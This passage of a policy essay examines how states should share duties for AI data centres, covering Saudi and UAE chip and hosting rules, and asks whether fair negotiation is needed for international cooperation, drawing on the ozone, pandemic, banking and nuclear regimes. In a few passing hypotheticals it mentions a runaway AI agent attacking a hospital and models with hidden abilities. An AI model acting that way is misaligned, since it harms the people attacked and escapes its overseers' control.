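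Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law provides for three types of hub. In a private hub, a foreign government runs the site alone, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025). In an extended hub, an outside operator runs the site under shared oversight. In a virtual hub, a provider approved by the Saudi regulator hosts foreign AI systems, and the customer's home country has jurisdiction and enforces its own law, according to TransPerfect Legal's *Saudi Arabia’s Global AI Hub Law*.

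None of this seems to be in force. The draft was still under review in June 2026, according to the Across Africa News blog post *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026). DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy* (2026), published in July, opens with a list of new Saudi AI policies that does not include the draft.

If the law passes, an affected state could have trouble finding anyone to help. Suppose the Brazilian firm had rented a virtual hub. The machines would be in Saudi Arabia, but Portugal would have to persuade Brazil to act. Saudi Arabia could not escape its duties this way, because two countries cannot agree between themselves to reduce what either owes a third. Having less control over a site normally lowers the standard of due diligence, but Saudi Arabia would have chosen to give up that control. It should therefore get commitments from the guest country in return, such as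 identifying customers and answering complaints, and should keep the right to cut the power in an emergency.

Under a US rule in force since 10 July, only named recipients in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) can import advanced AI chips without a licence (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). The recipients are the UAE's government agencies, eight US technology companies and their subsidiaries, and two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42. The two Emirati companies' approvals lapse on 6 April 2027 unless the companies become American or obtain new approvals. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) points out that some press reports wrongly described the hardware as licence-free for the whole country.

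A US export control officer works in the Emirates to help prevent chips from being diverted. The host could lose its supply, so it has strong reasons to watch where its chips go. But the rule contains nothing about warning or helping a third country harmed by an AI system running on those chips.

Malaysia has taken a narrower step. Its trade ministry announced in July 2025 that anyone who exports or transships high-performance US AI chips from the country needs a permit. Like the Emirati terms, the permit rule concerns where the chips go, and it would not help Portugal find out who had attacked its hospital.

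### Who should carry the cost?

One objection to all these duties is that the host carries them while foreign companies take the profit. Neves (2026), in *Sustainable AI and the Imperative of Global Distributive Justice*, shares this concern and wants regulators to impose minimum environmental standards on companies under their authority, wherever those companies build. In her view, this does not interfere with the host's sovereignty because the obligation falls on the company and not on anyone in the host state.

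Her proposal would put more of the work on rich states, which can better afford it. The preprint attributes 71% of the impacts it models to companies covered by an EU directive on corporate due diligence, so a few regulators might be able to oversee much of the industry. But a host state may resent standards it had no part in writing, especially if they make its data centres more expensive. The proposal is also better suited to emissions and water use than to a runaway AI agent, which someone may need to stop within the hour.

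The usual reply to the objection is that hosting is voluntary and paid. This is persuasive for Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which are rich and have worked hard to attract data centres. It also strengthens Portugal's claim, because the host accepted the risk in return for investment, while Portugal never agreed to the risk and earns nothing from it.

The reply is weaker for poor hosts that have to outbid one another. This is a real danger in Africa, where Global Center on AI Governance's *Green AI Governance in Africa* describes countries as racing to attract large AI infrastructure. Suppose a data centre would bring in $30 million a year in tax and cost $3 million a year to supervise. If a neighbour offers a ten-year tax holiday and the host matches it, the host pays $3 million a year to supervise a site that yields no tax, though it may still gain some jobs. Hosts could avoid this loss by charging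 each provider for its own supervision and agreeing with their neighbours never to waive the fee.

If the payment goes to the treasury, it also does nothing for villagers whose wells run dry. They have a claim against their own government, and perhaps against the company, whatever the government and the company have agreed.

A host state that made a bad deal can fairly complain about the company and the company's home state, but not about Portugal. It should still have the provider identify the customer and stop the attack, which costs very little, and then argue about who pays for the rest.

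## Why might fair negotiation be necessary for cooperation?

A host state might reject environmental standards written abroad, such as those Neves proposes for data centres, because it had no say in them, even if it would benefit from them. Kaul (2010), in *Shaping a new internationalism of enlightened self-interest*, similarly reports that developing countries would not agree to the norm of responsible sovereignty without an effective say in international decisions, especially on what counts as responsible conduct. If that position was sincere, a host state might refuse even a sensible duty, such as identifying cloud customers, because other states had defined it.

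### What Kaul claims

Three years later, Kaul generalized the claim, arguing that fairness, and process fairness in particular, "will, increasingly, be a precondition for successful international cooperation". Process fairness means that every party concerned has an effective say in the negotiation, while outcome fairness means that the parties can accept how the agreement divides costs and benefits.

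Kaul argues that a global public good affects nearly everyone, but often only a few governments decide what form it takes. The others want their views taken seriously as well as a place in the negotiations, and nobody can compel them to cooperate. In 2022 she described the remedy as matching who consumes a good with who helps to provide it, who makes the decisions and who benefits. She would also keep "carrots" and "sticks" (rewards and threats) out of the negotiations, since the commitments have to be voluntary.

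The word "increasingly" makes the claim partly a forecast. Kaul expected fairness to matter more as power spread to more countries and as voters held their governments to account. *Does Fairness Matter in Global Governance?*, a working paper from the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, makes a similar forecast but calls it a conjecture. An article archived by Global Policy Forum, a group that monitored the UN, suggests another reason. Older agreements mostly covered border issues and relations between countries, whereas newer ones require states to align their domestic policies, which is harder to negotiate.

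The last of these reasons applies well to AI, because rules on what a company must test and log are domestic law. The spread of power is a weak reason here, because countries without leading AI companies have less to bargain with over AI than over, say, greenhouse gas emissions.

Kaul is also less firm elsewhere in the 2013 text, where she says only that fairness "may be an important factor" in whether countries enter into agreements and comply with them. A single lasting success on unfair terms would refute the claim that fairness is a precondition for cooperation, but it would hardly weaken the claim that fairness is one factor among several.

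### No agreement, no compliance or no legitimacy?

Cooperation can be "successful" in different senses, so the claim has three possible readings:

- Agreement: states will not sign terms that they had no fair chance to negotiate.
- Compliance: they may sign, but they will not do what they promised.
- Legitimacy: they may sign and comply, but they and their citizens will not accept the arrangement as rightful.

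Cooperation seems easiest to check if it means agreement, since one can count signatures. The count can mislead, though, because almost any government will sign a treaty that requires nothing of it. For treaties with a deep commitment, *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* relays a distinction between the incentives a country needs to ratify the treaty, to remain in it, and to comply with it.

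The economist Scott Barrett, in the opening chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), argues that signing a treaty and complying with it are one decision. A state that expects to break a treaty has good reason not to join it, so negotiators may weaken the terms to keep that state in. If he is right, unfair talks might produce a treaty so weak that every state can sign and obey it without changing anything, rather than one that states refuse to sign or cheat on.

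The legitimacy reading is almost true by definition if "legitimate" means that the parties regard the agreement as fair. It is informative about cooperation only if a lack of legitimacy has consequences. One consequence, according to Kaul, is that citizens may stop supporting negotiations they think are unfair. The damage could take years to appear, for instance when voters elect a government that promised to leave the agreement. Kaul adds that fairness at home also matters, because a government that shares the gains among its own people negotiates from a stronger position.

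### Albin's framework, from agenda to compliance

*Getting to Fairness*, by the political scientist Cecilia Albin, offers the most practical account of what a fair negotiation involves. Senior negotiators told her in interviews that fairness was not their main aim, which was usually something like clean air, disarmament or access to markets. But they almost always had to take it into account to find terms that others would accept. This is good evidence that fairness constrains negotiators in practice, but not that talks fail without it. Albin also found that negotiators treat fairness as a balanced settlement of conflicting claims, because no single principle, such as equal shares or payment according to means, suits every party.

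Her framework follows a negotiation through five stages.

The agenda is set before bargaining begins, so a party with no influence over it may end up discussing only other parties' concerns. Albin wants the agenda to cover every side's essential interests. She says new trade talks failed to launch in Seattle in 1999 partly because rich countries wanted to discuss electronic commerce while poorer ones were still waiting for better market access for their textiles and farm goods.

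She would give seats in the talks to as many affected parties as possible, including some that are not states. Because not everyone can attend, she would choose parties by what they add to the talks' representativeness, legitimacy and effectiveness. This test is narrower than Kaul's principle that those affected should have a say.

Procedure covers the rules, venue and conduct of the talks. All parties should help choose the rules and have the information they need. Small delegations are at a disadvantage when technical meetings overlap, because they cannot send someone to each. Albin rules out heavy-handed pressure, but she also expects weaker parties to compromise, so a government that blocks everyone else until it gets all it wants is not negotiating fairly.

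A fair outcome is one that the parties accept freely and that leaves each with a net benefit. In her view, a fair process makes such an outcome more likely but does not guarantee it.

Finally, Albin thinks that parties who had a real hearing are more likely to identify with an agreement and carry it out, while those who had none are unlikely to sign or implement it voluntarily. In *Negotiating International Cooperation*, Albin also argues that disputes over fairness are a common obstacle in every phase, from setting the agenda to compliance.

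One feature of the framework makes it hard to test. Albin lists compliance by all parties among the marks of a fair outcome. An agreement that states ignored would then count as unfair by definition, and nobody could find a fair one that failed in this way. It is better to judge fairness without looking at compliance and then see whether the two go together. Five questions are enough for this:

1. Who set the agenda? Look for a topic that a weaker party put there.
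2. Who was present? What matters is the room where negotiators settled the text, and whether each delegation had staff who could follow the discussion.
3. Who could change the text? Compare drafts and look for a clause that is different because a weaker party asked.
4. Who could refuse? A formal right to say no is worth little if using it would leave a state worse off than before the talks began.
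5. Who gained? Compare each party's position with the one it held before the talks, and with what the others received.

The last question concerns the outcome, and the rest concern the process. Suppose fifteen countries draft a code for testing AI agents, then invite ninety more to a two-day conference to adopt it. The ninety are present and may be free to refuse, but they did not set the agenda and cannot change the text. If the code prevents break-ins everywhere, they also gain from it. Kaul would still object to this process, but many governments would probably be content with it. The question about changing the text is the most revealing, because organizers can easily invite others without giving up any control.

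### Splitting ten units

Suppose a large state, A, and a small state, B, can make a safety agreement worth 10 units in all. They can split the gain 5–5 or 9–1 in A's favor, and if B refuses, both get nothing. If B cares only about its own gain, it accepts 9–1, because 1 is more than 0. A knows this and offers no more, so the agreement goes ahead on unfair terms.

People often behave differently in the ultimatum game, an experiment with the same structure. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Many players reject very small offers. If B refuses anything below 3 units, the 9–1 offer fails and both states lose, whereas 5–5 succeeds. A 7–3 split would also succeed, so the terms need not be equal for B to sign.

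A may not know which kind of state B is. If B accepts a 9–1 split with probability p, offering it is worth 9p to A on average, while offering an equal split is worth a guaranteed 5. The 9–1 offer is better for A if p is above 5/9, or about 56%, so A has a selfish reason to offer the equal split only if it sees at least a 44% risk of refusal.

Governments may not behave like the players. A minister who rejects a safety agreement gives up a benefit on behalf of millions of people, which should make refusal harder. But the minister may fear looking weak to voters or want a reputation for toughness. If refusing 1 unit today brings an offer of 5 next year, refusal is good bargaining. A refusal therefore doesn't prove that a government cares about fairness.

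The example also illustrates the role of outcomes better than that of process. Even a B that refuses small shares might accept 5–5 if A had dictated the agreement. Process would matter here mainly by changing what A offers. Albin points out that a full hearing lets parties trade concessions on issues they value differently. For example, A might never have thought of training B's inspectors without asking B. Suppose that this training would lower A's share by 1 unit and raise B's by 3. Adding it to the 9–1 split gives 8–4, so the total rises to 12 and B signs.

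How much a refusal costs depends on the type of good:

| Situation | Total benefit if small states accept any gain | Total benefit if one small state refuses its share |
|---|---|---|
| Two states, and both must take part | 10 | 0 |
| Weakest link, with one large and four small states | 10 | 0 |
| Best effort, where A can act alone | 10 | 8 |

In the weakest-link case, an equal split gives each of the five states 2 units, while a lopsided split gives the large state 9 and each of the four small states 0.25. If any state refuses, all five get nothing, as when one country allows the release of dangerous model weights that the others forbid. If each small state independently has a 90% chance of accepting the lopsided terms, the chance that all four accept is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. With twenty small states, it would be about 12%.

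Even so, the large state might gamble, because with four small states, a 66% chance of 9 units is worth 5.9 on average, much more than the 2 units from an equal split. Cooperation can therefore depend on fair terms even when the strongest state has no reason to offer them. The small states can also wreck the agreement if each holds out for 3 units, since together they would demand 12, more than the agreement is worth.

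Suppose the good is a best-effort one, such as a new technique for detecting hidden abilities in a model, and A could supply 8 of the 10 units by itself. A would keep 7, and B would get 1 because A cannot shut B out. A now rejects the 5–5 split because it does better alone, and B gains nothing from a 9–1 split. Both would gain from 8–2. If B insists on 3, A gains nothing by agreeing and goes ahead alone, and the world loses only 2 of the 10 units. Kaul's claim is therefore weaker for best-effort goods than for containment.

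### Barrett: an agreement lasts if staying in pays

Barrett explains cooperation without relying on fairness. He argues that agreements between states must be self-enforcing, which means that every member does better by staying in than by leaving. The threat that keeps a member in has to be severe enough to hurt, and it has to be credible, which it is only if the states that have to carry it out are better off doing so.

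Barrett uses the example of the United States and Canada, which share the Great Lakes. Suppose, using invented figures, that cutting pollution costs each country 4 units and that each country's cut is worth 3 units to both. If both cut, each gets 6 − 4 = 2. If one cheats, it gets 3 and the other gets −1. The cheated country can raise its result from −1 to 0 by polluting too, so its threat to do so is credible. Cheating would then bring 0 instead of 2, so both countries keep the agreement.

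With ten countries, the same threat fails. If all cut pollution, each gets 30 − 4 = 26. If one cheats, it gets 27 and the other nine get 23 each. The nine could punish it by polluting again, but each would fall from 23 to 0, so nobody believes they will. Members can still punish a little. According to *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, a coalition in such models does more when a country joins, to reward it, and less when a country leaves, to punish it. The agreement is stable when no member gains by leaving.

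Barrett's remedy is to change what states gain and lose. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer restricted trade with countries outside the treaty, and rich members later agreed to pay the extra costs of poorer ones. Kaul wants to keep such penalties and rewards out of negotiations. Albin explains the same treaty as a balance between several principles of fairness, pointing to the financial help and a ten-year exemption for developing countries. Both explanations fit, because the payments that made joining worthwhile also made the treaty fairer.

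They differ on how much a poor country must receive. For Barrett's purposes, it's enough that joining leaves the country no worse off, so the rich members could keep almost all the gain. In the ten-unit example, even a hundredth of a unit would satisfy B.

Barrett leaves some room for fairness. He cites experiments in which people were willing to pay their fair share towards a public good but held back if they expected others not to pay, even when holding back left them worse off. He also notes that the more widely states share the cost of UN peacekeeping, the stronger the pressure becomes to change who makes the decisions. This supports part of Kaul's claim, but it suggests that states get a say because they contribute, not because the decisions affect them. A country that AI agents might harm, but that contributes no money, chips or expertise, has little to withhold. Its best chance of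 influence is in a weakest-link problem, where the other states need it to comply.

### Gruber: joining because the alternative is worse

Lloyd Gruber argues in *Ruling the World* that states may join an arrangement voluntarily and still end up worse off than before it existed. They join because the winners have what he calls "go-it-alone power", the ability to proceed without them. He applies this theory to European monetary union and to NAFTA, the trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico.

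Suppose that A and B each get 4 units of benefit from the present situation. A then sets up a new system with a third country, which raises A's benefit to 7 and cuts B's to 1, because B loses business to the members. If B joins, A gets 9 and B gets 2. B joins because 2 is more than 1, though it would prefer that the system did not exist. Nobody needs to threaten B, because A gains from the system whether or not B joins. Refusing would leave B with 1 unit rather than its original 4, so the fairness test has to be based on how much worse off a refusal would leave a country than it was before the talks.

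If many arrangements are like this, the agreement reading of Kaul's claim is wrong, and so is the compliance reading as long as leaving would make a state worse off. The legitimacy reading could still be right, since B may resent the system for decades. Kaul comes close to Gruber's view in a 2022 passage, where she writes that many states, perhaps a clear majority, continue to go along with the present system of international governance, possibly because they value the recognition that UN membership brings and see no persuasive alternative. If they stay in the system because they lack an alternative, they are not staying because it is fair.

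However, the theory applies only if A gains by going ahead without B, as it does here by getting 7 instead of 4. If going ahead without B brought A only 3, B could hold out for better terms. With a pure weakest-link good, no state can go it alone, because the benefit disappears as soon as one stays out. Go-it-alone power is greatest where a state controls something it can deny to others, such as access to a large market or a supply of chips. It shrinks if a rival power offers B a comparable system.

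In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, a review of Gruber's book, Richard Rosecrance praises its insight into why states join such institutions but disagrees with its explanation of why the institutions have grown stronger and more numerous. Gruber's later paper, *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations* (2005), asks whether unequal power and possible changes of government might help explain why so many new institutions are flexible. A powerful state might leave its partners some freedom because it fears that their next governments would otherwise abandon the deal. Its partners would then get better terms, even though fairness was not the aim.

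### What evidence would tell them apart?

The fact that a fairly negotiated agreement lasts is only weak evidence for Kaul and Albin's view. Powerful states tend to consult states whose help they need, and that need might explain both the consultation and the agreement's success. A fair process also tends to produce better terms, which Barrett would expect to last however they were negotiated.

Comparing agreements that offer similar gains but were negotiated differently would be more useful. Suppose two rules on reporting AI incidents each give B 4 units out of 10, but A dictated one and B helped write the other. On Barrett's or Gruber's theory, B should treat the two alike. Kaul and Albin would expect B to be slower to sign the dictated rule, or to apply it less thoroughly.

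A state's refusal can be informative if the state loses something by refusing. A government that turns down a beneficial agreement and complains of exclusion may be sincere, or it may be holding out for a larger payment. Its next move can help distinguish the two. If money alone brings it back, Barrett's explanation is enough. If it refuses the money and returns only when it can help rewrite the text, that is good evidence for Kaul's explanation.

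If states kept obeying dictated rules that failed all four questions about process and were burdensome to follow, that would be the strongest evidence against Kaul. Their obedience would fit Barrett's theory if every member was better off than before the rules existed, and Gruber's if the weaker members were worse off but stayed because leaving would be worse still.

The timing of any failure is also evidence of its cause. If states obey only to avoid the penalties for leaving, they should keep complying until those penalties weaken or a better alternative appears. If unfairness itself undermines cooperation, they should delay complying even while the penalties remain. Because Kaul says "increasingly", rules that a few powers imposed in the 1960s are weaker evidence against her forecast than rules they have imposed since she made it.

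## Have unfairly negotiated rules failed in other fields?

International rules on disease, the ozone layer, banking, money laundering and nuclear weapons are old enough to test Kaul's claim. Six well-known cases can show why some governments refused the rules and others gave in, but not how often unfair rules fail, because the cases weren't chosen at random. They also help separate the three readings of the claim, because a government can sign a rule without following it, or follow a rule it resents.

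### Indonesia's virus samples

Since 1952, laboratories in many countries have sent influenza samples to a network that the World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates. The network tracks how the viruses change and picks strains for vaccines. Companies used to receive those strains free, and the countries that had supplied the viruses had no right to a share of the vaccine.

Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 bird flu samples to the World Health Organization's (WHO) laboratory network. By then it had more human deaths from the virus than any other country. It had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without asking. Under WHO guidance from 2005, the network's laboratories were not to pass samples to outsiders without the supplier's permission. Siti Fadilah Supari, the health minister, argued that Indonesia was giving away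 the raw material for a vaccine it would not be able to afford.

Other countries could not easily replace the virus samples Indonesia withheld. A vaccine based on an old strain may not work, and a mutation that let the virus spread between people might well have appeared in Indonesia first. In May 2007 WHO's members called for new terms, which took four years to negotiate. The swine flu pandemic of 2009 began during the talks and showed that Supari had a point, because rich countries had reserved most of the early vaccine.

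Under the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011, countries should quickly share viruses that could cause a pandemic. Companies that use WHO's influenza laboratory network pay half of its running costs. A vaccine maker that receives viruses must sign a contract with WHO and choose from a list of commitments, such as donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as doses are produced. The framework is not a treaty, but the contracts bind the companies.

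This is probably the best case for Kaul's argument. A state with little say refused to cooperate, the refusal worried others, and the dispute ended in rules that the state had helped to write. But it doesn't prove that Indonesia was motivated by fairness. In February 2007 it signed a preliminary agreement with a US company, Baxter, to exchange samples for help in making vaccines, which looks more like a search for a better deal. The case also can't show whether a claim to vaccines or a part in the drafting would have been enough alone to settle the dispute, because suppliers gained both at the same time.

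### Bringing India and China into the ozone treaty

Industrialized countries did most of the bargaining over the 1987 Montreal Protocol because they made and used most of the CFCs, the refrigerant and aerosol gases that destroy ozone. The original text gave developing countries ten extra years but promised them no definite sum. India and China, with more than a third of the world's people, did not join. They used few CFCs at the time, but both expected many families to buy their first refrigerator. Cheap CFC production there could have cancelled out much of the reduction elsewhere.

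At a meeting in London in 1990, the members agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. The fund would have $160 million for its first three years, and up to $80 million more if other countries, chiefly India and China, joined. Developing countries received seven of the fourteen seats on the committee that runs the fund. Any decision put to a vote there needs a two-thirds majority overall and a majority among both the developing and the developed countries. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

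Barrett would predict something much like the extra $80 million for two reluctant countries, and the threat of losing trade with members also pushed them to join. But the money doesn't explain why developing countries got seats. Donors could have offered the same sum and kept control of it, as at the World Bank, where votes broadly followed financial contributions. Because they gave up control, it seems that the developing countries also cared about the process, or at least didn't trust the donors to keep paying.

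Countries have mostly complied with the protocol. Every UN member had ratified it by 2009, and production of CFCs almost ended. In 2018, scientists detected unexpected emissions of one CFC. They traced a large part of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell again. Few other treaties let outsiders check compliance by sampling the air.

### The unfinished pandemic agreement

The WHO Pandemic Agreement would extend the influenza bargain to other diseases. WHO's members adopted it in May 2025, after more than three years of talks open to all members. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce, including at least 10% of production as a donation. The members left the details to an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS), and countries cannot sign the agreement until the annex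 is finished.

They missed their first deadline and, in May 2026, extended the talks by a year (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). African countries and the European Union have since proposed rival models. Both include binding contracts with companies, but they differ on where samples and genetic data should stay and when a company starts to owe something in return. In the African model, the country or region always keeps its samples and data. A manufacturer gains access by accepting its terms and signing a benefit-sharing contract with WHO (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

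The sharpest dispute is over whether users can obtain genetic sequences anonymously. Developed countries want to allow this, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. WHO would then find it hard to ask a company for its share of the vaccine, because it wouldn't know who had used the data. Some delegations reply that companies may be able to get the sequences anyway. Pakistan answered at a November meeting that finding data somewhere is not the same as having lawful and traceable access to it. Indonesia, speaking for a group of countries from several regions, said at the same meeting that nobody wants to "depend on charity" in the next pandemic.

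The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a final text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Negotiators reported significant progress and plan three more sessions, in January, February and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026).

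This supports Kaul less than it first appears to. Countries that expect to supply pathogens won't commit themselves until they know what they will receive, but the procedure has been unusually open. Buder reports that more than 80 states, mostly African countries and members of the group for which Indonesia spoke, had put forward concrete drafts by December 2025. The disagreement is therefore mainly about the outcome. The open procedure may even have slowed the talks, because it let many governments defend their positions. Ramakrishnan (2026), writing for the advocacy group Third World Network in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that a few delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes.

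The countries that supply samples also have less power than Indonesia had in 2007. Laboratories can now rebuild many viruses from a published genetic sequence, so withholding samples may gain a country little once the sequence is public. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, left WHO in January 2026, so fair terms among the remaining members may not bind those companies.

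### Bank capital and money laundering

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision wrote its first capital rules in 1988. Capital is money from a bank's owners, and similar funds, that can absorb losses. The committee had twelve member countries, all rich, and most of the world had no seat. Its members had started from a deal between the United States and Britain. Those two countries controlled access to the financial markets in New York and London, which gave other countries a strong reason to join.

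The rules required banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. A bank that lent $100 million to an ordinary company needed $8 million of capital. It needed none if it lent the same sum to the government of a country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, but it needed $8 million for a foreign-currency loan to most other governments. All twelve countries that wrote the rules belonged to the OECD. The rules thus gave banks a reason to charge governments outside the OECD more, however well those governments managed their finances.

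More than a hundred countries nevertheless adopted the rules. They had good reasons, since banks with more capital are less likely to fail and foreign lenders and regulators trusted banks that met the standard. A government that rejected the rules could expect its banks to pay more for loans and have trouble opening branches abroad.

The political scientist Andrew Walter studied how East Asian governments adopted international financial standards after the crisis of 1997–98, and called much of it "mock compliance". Governments passed the required rules, then let regulators overlook banks that broke them. This only partly supports the compliance reading of Kaul's claim, because local banks and politicians wanted leniency to avoid expensive rules, and they might have wanted it just as much if their government had helped to write those rules.

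The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) used more direct pressure. The G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, set up the sixteen-member body in 1989 to fight money laundering. In 2000 it began publishing a list of "non-cooperative" countries and territories, and none of the first fifteen listed was a member. It eventually listed 23 and had removed them all by late 2006, after they changed their laws. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being on the FATF's later "grey list" reduces the capital flowing into a country by 7.6% of GDP on average.

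Laws changed much more than behaviour did. By the FATF's own count, 76% of countries had satisfactorily put its standards into law or regulation in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and J.C. Sharman posed as customers and asked more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries to set up companies for them. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, which the FATF's standards require.

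Which firms broke the rule weakens this evidence for Kaul. Firms in tax havens, the usual targets of the lists, followed it more often than firms in rich countries. If having a say made countries comply, the states that wrote the standard should have complied more than the outsiders. Pressure seems to have worked where the FATF applied it, and the powerful members faced less of it.

### An unequal treaty that almost everyone joined

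People who want to cap AI training sometimes cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as a model. The treaty openly divides states into two classes. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep their nuclear weapons because they had tested them before 1967. Every other member gives up the right to have any and accepts inspections. About 190 states have joined. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never did, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

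The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the main drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and co-chaired the Geneva committee that discussed them. Most countries had no seat on the committee, but eight of its members belonged to neither superpower's alliance. Pressure from those eight and from the superpowers' allies changed the text. Countries without nuclear weapons gained a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. They also gained a 25-year limit on the treaty, after which its members would decide whether to continue it. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely.

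The process was lopsided but not simply dictated, and most members gained from the outcome. A country with no plans for a bomb gave up little and received some assurance that its neighbours wouldn't build one. Nina Tannenwald notes that countries increasingly accept that they can't achieve nuclear security alone and have to consider what others need to feel secure. The treaty is therefore strong evidence against the idea that an agreement must treat its members equally, but Kaul doesn't claim that. It is weaker evidence against her view that members need a say.

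Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have complied with it, though Iraq and Libya both ran secret weapons programmes while they were members. The treaty's legitimacy is weaker. Developing countries see the norms against proliferation as unjust because those norms widen a technological gap, according to *Justice and Negotiation* (Druckman and Wagner, 2016). In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons altogether. Brazil has refused to accept stricter inspections, introduced in 1997, as long as the nuclear powers fail to disarm. Its refusal shows that resentful members may stay and keep the old bargain but decline to improve it.

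### What comparisons of many negotiations found

Case studies are easy to select to suit an argument. Albin and the psychologist Daniel Druckman compared larger sets of negotiations. Coders scored each one for four features of a fair process: whether the affected parties took part, whether they were treated fairly and heard, whether they agreed freely, and how open the talks were. They scored fairness of distribution separately, by how far principles such as equality, need or compensation guided the bargaining. They counted a negotiation as effective if it settled many issues quickly and thoroughly, with broad support.

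*Procedures matter* (Albin and Druckman, 2014) compared 22 bilateral and multilateral trade negotiations. In both kinds, fair procedure correlated very strongly with effective agreements, and significantly more strongly than fair distribution did. Fair distribution mattered only where the procedure was also fair. This is the best statistical support for Kaul's emphasis on process.

*Bargaining over Weapons* covered twenty arms-control negotiations, ten between two states and ten among more than two. Fair procedure had a strong effect in the two-party talks, but half of those cases accounted for most of the effect. It had no clear effect in the larger talks, where fair distribution was associated with more substantial agreements. Environmental negotiations show nearly the opposite pattern for procedure. Fair procedure was strongly linked to effectiveness in large talks and, if anything, to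 lower effectiveness in small ones.

Such differences could reflect real differences between the fields, or just small samples. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 with ten cases and about 0.88 with five. With so few cases, one or two unusual negotiations can easily change whether a result is significant.

Causation is uncertain too. Governments that already trust one another find it easier to negotiate openly and are more likely to succeed, so the same correlation would appear even if openness had no effect. The 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, which Druckman and Wagner cite as an example of unfair procedure and a weak result, illustrates the difficulty. A few leaders wrote the final text in private and several excluded governments objected, so the conference merely took note of it. But governments were far apart before the private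 drafting began, and more than 140 countries later associated themselves with the text.

The studies also deal more with reaching agreements than with keeping them. Druckman and Wagner do report an earlier comparison of eleven historical agreements that counted how many years each stayed in force. Principles of fair distribution were more central in the agreements that lasted. Fair procedure helped negotiators solve problems together and find terms that benefited both sides, but it had no relation to how long the agreement lasted. Eleven agreements is again a small sample, but the result fits Barrett's theory, in which an agreement lasts because of what its members get from it.

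### Unequal players and a shared target

Experiments can isolate causes by changing one thing at a time. In *Inequality, communication and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) gave the members of each group money and a fixed target to reach together through successive contributions. If a group fell short, its members faced a 50% chance of losing everything they had left. Some groups started with unequal amounts, and in some versions players could announce what they intended to contribute.

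Inequality made groups less likely to reach the target, while communication greatly increased their success. The groups that succeeded tended to even out their wealth during the game, and their rich players signalled early that they would give more.

An example with invented figures shows why inequality is an obstacle even for players who care only about money. Three rich players have 55 tokens each, three poor players have 25 each, and the group must raise 90. If everyone gives 15, the poor players keep 10 each. If nobody gives anything, they have an even chance of keeping 25, an average of 12.5, so equal contributions leave them worse off than failure would. If the rich give 20 each and the poor give 10, the poor keep 15 and the rich keep 35, which is better for both than the averages of 12.5 and 27.5 they would get if nobody gave anything.

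| | Keeps if everyone gives 15 | Keeps if rich give 20 and poor give 10 | Average if nobody gives and the group fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich player (starts with 55) | 40 | 35 | 27.5 |
| Poor player (starts with 25) | 10 | 15 | 12.5 |

The experiment supports outcome fairness quite directly but provides less clear evidence on process fairness. Announcing contributions helped players coordinate, but they could not change the rules the experimenters had set, so they had a much weaker voice than Kaul wants for states. The danger in the game also threatened every player. Rich players could not form a club that protected its members and left the others to their losses, as those who wrote the Basel rules could.

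### What separates the cases

| Case | What could outsiders withhold? | What did staying out cost them? | Was compliance real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza samples | The newest strains | Little | Contracts signed, but they take effect only in a pandemic |
| Ozone fund | Restraint in future CFC production | Trade with members | Mostly |
| Pandemic annex | Samples and data, with less effect once sequences are public | Little so far | Nothing to comply with yet |
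| Basel bank rules | Very little | Dearer loans and obstacles abroad | Often only formal |
| FATF standards | Enforcement at home | Foreign capital | Laws yes, practice much less |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Their own nuclear restraint | Nuclear supplies and, for some, sanctions | Mostly |

Indonesia's responses in two of these fields can be compared because it was an outsider in both within a few years. The FATF put it on the list in 2001. Indonesia passed its first law against money laundering in 2002, tightened it in 2003 after more pressure, and came off the list in 2005. In 2007 it defied WHO over influenza. It responded differently because its bargaining power was different, not because its government had started to care about fairness. Indonesian banks needed foreign banks far more than foreign banks needed them, whereas the world's vaccine makers needed Indonesian viruses.

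This suggests a narrower claim than Kaul's. States can successfully refuse unfair terms when they have something the states that wrote them need, and when those states can't easily punish them. If either condition is missing, unfair rules can spread widely. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't fit perfectly, because the nuclear powers badly wanted a promise from countries able to build a bomb that they wouldn't, and most of those countries signed anyway. But they won changes to the text, many had a nuclear ally to protect them, and nearly all benefited when their neighbours signed.

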